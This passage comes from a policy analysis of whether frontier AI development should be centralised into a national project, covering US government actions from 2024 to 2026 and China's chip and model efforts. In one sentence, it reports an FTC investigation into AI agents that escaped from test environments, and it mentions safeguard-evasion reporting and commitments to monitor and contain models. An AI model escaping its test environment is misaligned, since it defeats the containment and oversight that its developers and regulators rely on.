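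Barnett and Scher, who work at a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI, give a less favourable assessment. They rate an American national project as a high risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk for misuse by terrorists because fewer people would have access. They rate lightly regulated private development as a medium risk for war and authoritarian rule and a high risk for loss of control and misuse. By these ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, a national project would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risks of war and authoritarian rule.

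### The best of several firms

A merged project might also progress more slowly because its managers were worse than those at the best independent firm. Research speed depends on thousands of decisions about hiring, promotions, data and which experiments to run. With several independent firms, some will make these decisions much better than others and the country benefits from the best one, whereas a merger leaves it dependent on a single set of managers.

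A simple calculation shows how much management could matter. Suppose differences in management made research speed vary between firms with equal resources, following a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The fastest of five firms would have an expected speed of about 1.23, while a merged project with typical management would have a speed of 1. If the merger began with a five-month gain from extra compute, its slower progress would erase this gain in a little over two years. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the gain would last about 16 months.

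The government could avoid this loss by putting the best firm's managers in charge, but it would have to know which firm was best and resist sharing out the jobs for political reasons. Over time, it would also lose the comparison with other firms that showed who was best. The calculation leaves out secrets that merged teams could share, and it assumes that the project would have only one research group. Competing groups within the project, like those in the Manhattan Project, would preserve some of the benefit of competition if the managers moved chips to the more successful ones.

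### Why Forethought leans against it

Forethought concludes that centralising is probably net bad, mainly because of the concentration of power, but stresses that it is very unsure. Given the Chinese response it expects, it doubts that a merger would make the United States much more likely to win. Several developments could change its mind:

- Only a centralised project turns out to be capable of good enough security.
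- Regulation fails to restrain dangerous competition between Western companies.
- China doesn't speed up much, perhaps because it lacks chips.
- Someone finds a reliable way to make a single project share its technology and to prevent a coup.
- The danger from AI systems themselves, or from the spread of lethal technology, proves greater than the danger from concentrated power.
- A well-designed single project becomes politically achievable, or the only achievable versions of several projects turn out to be bad.

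The evidence on security is the most serious challenge to this verdict. Forethought assumes that the government could protect several labs, but admits to having no special expertise. Harris and Harris show how far the labs were from good security in 2025, but they don't show that a merger is the only solution. Protecting five labs would cost the government more than protecting one, though the cost would probably be small compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

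Some supporters consider this debate pointless because they think centralisation is coming anyway. Forethought agrees that if centralisation were certain, people should start designing a good version early, but it rejects three reasons for thinking it is. Rising training costs need not leave only one developer. A leading developer whose AI improves itself might pull far ahead, but regulators could stop that developer from dominating. A government that wants to be heavily involved can use contracts and partnerships, as it does with other defence suppliers.

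### Designs between one project and many

Governments could choose an option between a single monopoly and unregulated competition. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project would only train a general model on a huge amount of data and test it for safety. It would then have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them. This would combine chips for the most expensive step while giving customers a choice. But the project would still have access to each new model first, and it might refuse to share once it had become powerful enough to ignore the rules.

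Other designs keep the labs separate and limit how far one can get ahead. The leading lab might have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rival labs the weights (the trained parameters) of any model that took a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one. If the leading lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows tenfold in log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years, so the second rule would limit its lead to about 11 months. If better algorithms made effective compute grow fortyfold a year, the limit would be seven and a half months.

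Current leads between American companies are only two to four months, so the weight-sharing rule would make little difference today. It would matter if one lab pulled away, and the lead it allows, measured in months, would shrink as progress got faster. A tenfold difference in effective compute might still be dangerous if it meant the difference between an AI that needs human researchers and one that doesn't.

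Sharing weights would also make theft easier, because a spy could steal the model from the least secure of the labs that bought it. The rule could therefore weaken both a dominant American company and the American lead over China. Selling access without the weights carries less risk, although a rival could still learn from the model's answers. A third option is to require every lab to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would slow a reckless leader without giving its technology to anyone, but the body would gain a great deal of power and could not restrain a foreign lab.

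## What the United States government has done since 2024

Since 2024, American officials have compared their AI plans to the Manhattan Project, but the government has not merged any of the leading AI labs. Instead, it has bought AI from several of them, offered them access to government laboratories and data, threatened one, and signed a voluntary safety pledge with others. These measures differ in which resources they pool, if any, and in who they leave in charge.

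### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Washington Times, 2024). Congress created this bipartisan commission to report on how trade with China affects national security (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the proposal was the first of 32 recommendations and describes two powers that would support the program.

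The first was authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so suppliers take a risk when they build something expensive for the government, and a longer contract reduces that risk.

The second was a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority ratings the Pentagon can give an order and the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's AAA rating. If only one project had a DX rating, it could take chips that other labs were waiting for. However, MeriTalk reports that the Commission wanted the rating for AI development programmes in general, which would put AI companies ahead of other buyers but not ahead of one another.

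The Commission did not say who would run the project. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, DuPont built reactors because the army had decided that it needed plutonium. A contract that let companies choose their own methods and keep the results would give the government much less control.

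A contract for AGI would also be hard to write. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. So officials could reasonably disagree about whether a company had delivered AGI.

Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to report that the US had fallen behind. Intelligence can arrive too late, but the same reasoning would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing, as fear of a German bomb once justified the Manhattan Project. Congress has not created the programme the Commission wanted.

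### The Genesis Mission

President Trump came closest to announcing a national AI project on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo program. The Department of Energy said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

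The energy secretary runs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy already owns 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. The laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data, some of it secret.

The order directs the department to combine these resources in an American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train AI on government data, run simulations and control automated laboratories. For example, in a search for a better battery material, an AI system might propose several thousand compounds, a supercomputer would predict their behavior, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the most promising ones. The results would help train the next version of the AI.

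The order set the following deadlines, shown here with the dates on which they fell.

| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing power available from the government and its industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
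| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories could run experiments directed by AI |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, partnerships and scientific results |

**Is it a frontier AI project?** The mission mainly applies AI to science. The models named in the order are "scientific foundation models", which learn from large amounts of data in a field such as chemistry. Researchers can then adapt them to particular problems. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as the flagship initiative for using AI in science, uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. The order doesn't call for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't rule one out, since the platform must be able to support large-scale training.

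The department's hardware is also small by the standards of the leading labs. In October 2025, it announced a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, the machine would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is ample for specialised scientific models but not enough to overtake companies whose computing power is growing several-fold a year.

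In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. These were memoranda of understanding, which express an intention to work together but don't transfer chips, staff or trained models. The order requires the department to set rules that protect partners' trade secrets and determine who owns any inventions. The companies can therefore work with the same laboratories while keeping their methods secret from one another.

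The order provides no money and states seven times that the work depends on funds from Congress. The department announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and another $293 million of research funding in March 2026. Together, these amount to about half a percent of the $122 billion a year needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much as the two announcements combined on compute and infrastructure every six days.

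In February 2026, the department published 26 challenges, more than the 20 the order required. Scientific results will take longer to judge. The department can count publications and prototypes, but it would be hard to show that research had become twice as productive, and harder still to show how much of the gain came from the mission. Even clear success would be weak evidence of who leads in frontier AI, because a laboratory could discover a better battery using a model a year behind the frontier.

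The mission does pool the government's scientific data, which no company could have assembled by itself. If that data turned out to be important for training general models, access to it could also give a company an advantage. For now, the government is offering access to several competing companies, so the data is more likely to help them all than to put one far ahead.

### What a president can compel

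A government that wanted more than voluntary cooperation would probably start with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Four are relevant to AI:

- **Priority.** The president can require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before its other orders.
- **Allocation.** The president can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, with tighter conditions for controlling the civilian market.
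- **Information.** The government can demand information from companies about their ability to support national defence.
- **Voluntary agreements.** Competing companies can cooperate under a plan approved by the government and gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits.

With the first two powers, a president could try to make cloud companies run a government training project before serving their private customers. But the Act gives the president no direct authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

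The Defense Production Act also exempts employment contracts from its priority power, so a president couldn't use it to make researchers work for a national project. It no longer allows the government to seize property, because Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

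Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the Act to make a company change its product. Under the regulations for priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product. The government could answer that it wants the same model on different terms, or rely on its broader power to allocate services. A company might also claim that forcing it to retrain a model violates its right to free speech.

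A similar dispute arose over the power to demand information. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. Critics said this stretched a law about industrial capacity into a way of regulating AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026), before any court had settled the question.

### The threat against Anthropic

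In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which supplied it with Claude but barred the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either invoke the Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would pressure defence contractors to stop using its products.

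Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He objected that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but a separate case over the designation continued in Washington.

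Because the Pentagon never invoked the Act, the courts did not have to decide whether it could use the Act to force a developer to remove safeguards. The episode shows that the government can put severe pressure on a lab without owning it. But the pressure was credible partly because the Pentagon could turn to other labs. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. If only one company could have supplied the technology, the government would have found it much harder to stop working with that company, and might have had more reason to take control of it.

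### Contracts, shares and ownership

The main forms of government involvement in an AI company give the government very different powers, although people sometimes describe any involvement as a step towards nationalisation.

| Form of involvement | Example | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | A product or service on agreed terms |
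| Shareholding | In August 2025, the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel | Part of the profits, and sometimes votes |
| Compelled priority | Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | First use of a company's output while the order lasts |
| Ownership | The government took control of the railways in 1917 and returned them in 1920 | Control of the company's assets and plans |

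The railway example is imperfect because private shareholders still owned the companies, but it shows what pooling involves. The government ran competing railways as one system, so it could send trains by the best route whoever owned the track. An AI project that did the same would move chips and researchers between labs. Under its four contracts, the Pentagon instead bought from four competitors at once and left each to develop its own models.

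A shareholding may bring very little control. The government acquired its Intel shares for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the government got a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. With a similar veto at an AI lab, the government could stop the lab from releasing a model or selling itself to a foreign buyer, but couldn't direct its research.

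Proposals for public shareholdings in AI have mostly been about sharing profits. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Such a fund would spread the financial benefits without combining research. It might weaken competition a little, though, because a fund that owns shares in rival labs loses money on one when another takes its customers. If the fund had voting rights and used them to discourage price cuts or duplicated research, the labs could become less independent without merging.

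Nationalisation would go much further, and few people in the industry have called for it openly. In March 2026, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that technology companies would provoke it if they eliminated office jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said shortly before that AGI might be better as a government project, but that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path. Neither offered a plan. A government that took over a lab would have to compensate its owners, and because the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, it would almost certainly need Congress to authorise the takeover.

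### The White House Accord

During 2026, the government grew more concerned about frontier models' capabilities, especially in hacking, but it continued to rely on cooperation. On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a pre-release review of the most capable models. PPC Land describes the review as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. The same month, he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), they were to adapt the best commercial and open-source systems, so the armed forces would depend on the market for their models.

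On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. In an order signed that day, Trump told federal agencies to use the phrase instead of "artificial intelligence", but STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) points out that this sets no new technical standard.

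The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists four commitments:

1. Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and stop them from getting into computer systems they shouldn't enter.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems.
3. Hire an independent auditor to assess them.
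4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the internal team and the auditor.

The companies can leave without a legal penalty, and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The text originally had no timetable, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committees.

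Under the Accord, the companies' own boards remain in charge. The owners of all five leading American labs signed it, but of the five companies with the most AI chips, only Google and Meta did. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign. The Accord therefore covers frontier model developers much better than it covers AI hardware.

The pledge could make some forms of pooling legally riskier. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The Defense Production Act's protection for voluntary agreements might help, but only if the government followed the Act's procedure, which requires more than signing a one-page pledge at the White House.

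### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the Accord, Trump announced a committee called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

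Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no budget and no authority from Congress. Its members can still use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson, for example, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from test environments. His agency is preparing formal demands for information from the companies while the force he helps lead asks them to cooperate.

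The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and how to control AI models and hold someone accountable for them. These subjects do not include merging the labs or building a government model.

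The most significant change may be in what labs have to tell the government. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. The Force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports, but they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether reporting should become a legal duty. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government is looking for ways to check companies' safety claims independently. He opposes a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on.

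Democrats in Congress doubt that this will be enough. Hindustan Times reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer criticised the plan, Trahan for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer by questioning whether the Force would produce concrete protections. Their criticism has some merit, since a later president could dissolve the committee and the companies could abandon the Accord. But a company that depends on government contracts and permits may find it costly to ignore four senior officials, regardless of what the law requires.

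The Justice Department has set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, including the misuse of AI by foreign states. Prosecuting spies could help protect the American lead, but it wouldn't give the labs the guarded buildings or vetted staff that supporters of a national project want.

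### One project or several companies?

So far, the government has moved towards influencing several competing companies, which is a much smaller change than taking them over. Its officials can delay a purchase, open an investigation or demand a report, but company executives still decide which models to train and how to divide their chips between research and customers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

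The government can still concentrate capability without merging labs. Buying from only one lab, or giving only that lab access to secret data, could help it pull ahead. The decision to exclude Anthropic shows that political disputes can affect who gets government business. But these contracts are small compared with commercial revenue. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's contract equaled about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so losing the contract would do little to remove Anthropic from the frontier. A supply-chain designation is more dangerous to a lab because it can also drive away private customers.

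The new reporting system could make a later merger of the labs easier. Officials planning one would need to know which lab had the best models, how secure it was and who its most important researchers were, and they could learn some of this from regular reports and audits. The same information would help a government that wanted to keep the labs separate and regulate them well, so collecting it isn't evidence of a plan to merge them.

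A president who wanted to combine the labs' work could begin without nationalising them. Under the Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements, the labs could share methods or plan a joint training run with some protection from antitrust law. The attorney general would first have to consult the head of the FTC, Ferguson, who is already a vice chair of the Force, and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Such an agreement would look more like a consortium than a centralised project. The labs would still have to agree to join, and the leading ones would have the least reason to share what they know.

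## China: state mobilisation and many competing labs

So far, China has centralised its work on chips much more than its work on AI models. The state coordinates a secret national effort to build the machines that make advanced chips. The companies that train models compete with one another, and most of them publish much of their work. Many people expect China to centralise AI development before the United States does, because the Communist Party can direct companies and has run large state programmes before.

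### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Chinese leaders often point to the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, which the government has called "Two Bombs, One Satellite" since 1999. In January 1955, after American threats to use nuclear weapons during a crisis over Taiwan, Mao Zedong told senior officials that he wanted an atomic bomb.

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb and technical data, and the two countries exchanged hundreds of scientists. In 1958 China began building a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium. But in June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to end the nuclear help. China never received the prototype, and more than 1,400 Soviet advisers and technicians went home. The Chinese named their independent bomb project 596, after the year and month of Khrushchev's decision.

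One ministry ran the nuclear industry, but building the bomb also required the army, other ministries and the research institutes. In 1961 and 1962, senior officials disagreed about whether a country just out of a famine should continue the programme. The leadership decided to continue, and in November 1962 it put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a commission to coordinate the work. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970.

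China had an atomic bomb 64 months after the Soviet decision. Britain's postwar project took 69 months and the Soviet Union's took 48. The 64-month figure slightly overstates China's speed, because work at Lanzhou had begun before the Soviets left, but China was also much poorer than Britain.

China was catching up in all of these technologies. It was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon and the fifth to launch a satellite on its own rocket. Its physicists had to work out much of the hydrogen bomb's design themselves, but they knew that three other countries had already built one. The programme is good evidence that a poor state can gain on the leaders by concentrating its resources, but it is little evidence of whether such a state could find a method that nobody else had.

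Concentrating the programme also exposed it to domestic politics. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society, radicals persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the country's nuclear centre in Qinghai.

### The new whole-of-nation system

Xi Jinping's government has revived the approach as the "new whole-of-nation system". The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* defines it as the Party mobilising state and market resources to make breakthroughs in technologies essential to national power. The system is new mainly because China now has a large private sector, which it lacked under Mao.

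In March 2023 Xi created a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee it. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) compares this body to Zhou's commission. Naughton (2023) interprets the change as Xi imposing more centralised direction after several years of bottom-up experiments.

The Party's priorities for 2026 to 2030 show where it wants to use the system. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, system software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not listed there but appears three articles later, in a passage on the digital economy that calls for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology but is mostly about using AI in science, industry, culture and public services. Because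 the listed fields are only examples, the omission doesn't prove that the Party has ruled out a similar effort for AI.

The system is less centralised than its name suggests. The state and industry publish lists of technical problems and fund research institutes to solve them. Local governments pair companies with universities, and about two dozen consortia operate at national level. Groenewegen-Lau compares this to China's Olympic programme, in which many local competitions feed a national selection. In industrial policy, officials judge companies by how much they export.

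He doubts that the system concentrates resources. Other researchers have counted around 50 priority technologies, which he considers far too many, and he finds no clear ranking in data on research funding, investment, publications or patents. He also describes a gap between universities, which produce many inventions, and companies, which are good at mass-producing proven technology but avoid risky basic research. China is weakest at the stage in between, turning new inventions into products.

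### The machines that make chips

China's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project is in lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuits on silicon. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them put a layer of water under the lens to print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from selling any to customers in China.

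A DUV machine can print some of the same patterns by exposing a layer several times, but each extra exposure adds another chance of error. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure has a 1% chance of ruining it. About 90% of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, compared with about 67% with four.

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to two people with knowledge of the project. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

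The project is part of a chip strategy run by Ding Xuexiang, who heads the new Commission. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Recruits received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some worked under false names. Huawei keeps its own teams isolated from one another, much as the Manhattan Project did. The project has salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, but it has struggled to match the precision mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

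Later news has been mixed.

| Effort | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic immersion DUV machines | Production began in 2026 | Volume: about five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Generated EUV light in 2025 | Good enough optics and a first working chip |
| Langdao Silex's EUV light source | A prototype with an output of just over 15 watts | Power: commercial machines need hundreds of watts |

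*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the start of DUV production as a step towards limited commercial use, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares that production with ASML's output. The figures for the EUV light source come from *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT. Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, says it could commercialise the source in three to five years. But the source is only one component, and experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

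According to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but did not say when it would be ready. Meanwhile, Huawei is trying to get more from older machines by packing circuits more densely and shortening the connections between them.

China can already make AI processors without EUV. Huawei designs them, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures them on older equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their real performance. Huawei overtook Nvidia partly because Nvidia's official exports to China stopped for a time. SMIC's manufacturing is still well behind. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, report that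 the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, a Huawei phone processor, performed like the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

### Why copying suits central direction

ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China makes working chips by 2030, it will have taken about five years from its own prototype, although making a few working chips is much easier than building a machine that a factory can run every day. China can hope to go faster because ASML has already shown that firing lasers at drops of molten tin is a workable way to produce the light.

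Reuters describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart lithography parts and try to reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and workers who succeed get a bonus. Managers can pay for progress part by part because the whole machine already exists. They can also divide the work among institutes, measure each result against the original, and hire people who have built one before. In Levin and Maas's terms, this problem has a large surface area and is already on the runway.

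Managers could not run a search for a new AI method this way, because if researchers don't know what is missing, nobody can divide it into parts or pay a bonus for each one. They would have to choose among approaches that might all fail, as Japan's planners did in the 1980s when they chose logic programming. China's plans include some searches of this kind. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* distinguishes catching up in existing chips from "leapfrogging" to new kinds of semiconductor that have no commercial supply chain yet. Central direction is much riskier for the second aim.

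Copying doesn't always need central direction, though. Chinese AI labs have caught up with many American models by studying published research and released systems, and they worked separately because a single lab can afford to do this. An EUV lithography machine needs new mirrors, lasers, chemicals and control systems at the same time, and no single Chinese company could pay for the whole supply chain. In lithography, the state therefore provides funding and coordination that the market probably wouldn't have supplied.

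Central direction has drawbacks even in lithography. Kim Hyung-joon, an engineering professor in Seoul, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, so they publicise prototypes that are far from commercial use. Outsiders can check such claims when the target is known, for example by comparing 15 watts with the hundreds that a factory needs. A claim to be halfway to AGI would be much harder to test.

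### The competing model labs

China's model developers have different owners and sources of money.

| Developer | Main source of money | Policy on weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Publishes its main models |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Publishes many models but keeps some of the best closed |
| Moonshot AI | Venture capital, and technology companies including Alibaba | Has published its leading models since 2025 |
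| Zhipu | Venture capital, local-government funds and a stock-market listing in January 2026 | Publishes its main models |
| Xiaomi | Sales of phones, appliances and cars | Publishes models |
| ByteDance | Advertising on TikTok and its Chinese apps | Keeps its best models closed |

Most of this money is private. In early 2025, a state-backed national fund for AI started with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A few weeks later, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The state has committed more money to chips. The latest round of its main semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024.

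The Chinese labs' releases give them some of the benefits of pooling without a merger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, used a design very similar to one DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. Because many of the labs' most useful methods are already public, a merger would give their researchers fewer secrets to share than a merger of American labs would. But American companies can read the same papers and download the same models, so this sharing helps China catch up but not get ahead.

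The Chinese labs have stayed within about seven months of the American frontier on average, despite having far less revenue and fewer chips than American labs.

Local governments help the labs with cheap land and electricity, and subsidise computing power for small companies. Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, a translation of the outline that the legislature approved in March 2026, includes a national computing network. This is part of a policy of building data centres in the west to serve the crowded east. Such a network can send customers' jobs to wherever there is spare capacity, but it wouldn't by itself combine the chips for one giant training run. The state also holds large amounts of data that companies can't easily get. Trivium China thinks releasing it for training could give Chinese developers a meaningful edge.

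The state restricts the labs too. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and keep the chatbots' answers within the Party's political limits. In 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips and reportedly told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign ones. According to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), the leadership has pressed labs much less on how they train their models than on using domestic hardware.

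This pressure shows that the two policies conflict. Buying Huawei's chips gives Huawei money and experience, which helps China's chip industry in the long run. But a lab that has to rewrite its software for less mature chips will probably train its next model later. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would be more likely to let its labs buy every good chip they could get. The government's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition and fears that the United States could cut off supplies again. A Party text in China Daily (2025) compares relying on foreign core technology to building a house on borrowed foundations.

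### What would pooling China's chips achieve?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI adds that the Chinese figure covers companies, not the government, so the state would have to take the chips from firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

If the 5% share applies to the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation, Chinese companies owned about 800,000. OpenAI used 1.74 million. A project that took every Chinese-owned chip would have had less than half of OpenAI's computing power and would have ranked fifth among the world's labs, between Meta and SpaceXAI.

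The time-gained rule converts these ratios into months. The table assumes, as before, that a leading lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. It also assumes that China's largest lab has a fifth of the country's chips, but that share is only a guess.

| China | United States | American advantage in compute | Gap from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab | OpenAI | 10.9 times | 12 months |
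| All Chinese-owned chips | OpenAI | 2.2 times | 4 months |
| All Chinese-owned chips | Five merged labs | 7.7 times | 10 months |

Pooling would therefore remove about eight months of China's disadvantage in compute. Although the actual gap is only seven months, a pooled Chinese project would probably move closer to the frontier but stay behind it, because it would still have less than half of OpenAI's compute. The actual gap is already shorter than compute alone would suggest, partly because Chinese labs copy what works elsewhere, and copying can't take them past the labs they copy. If the United States merged its labs in response, the gap due to compute would be almost as wide as before.

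The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A project that pooled every chip Chinese companies owned would still have needed over nine times that many additional chips to match OpenAI at the end of 2025. Rented chips may matter more, but the state can't easily seize a data centre in Malaysia, and a declared national project would give the US government a strong reason to stop such rentals.

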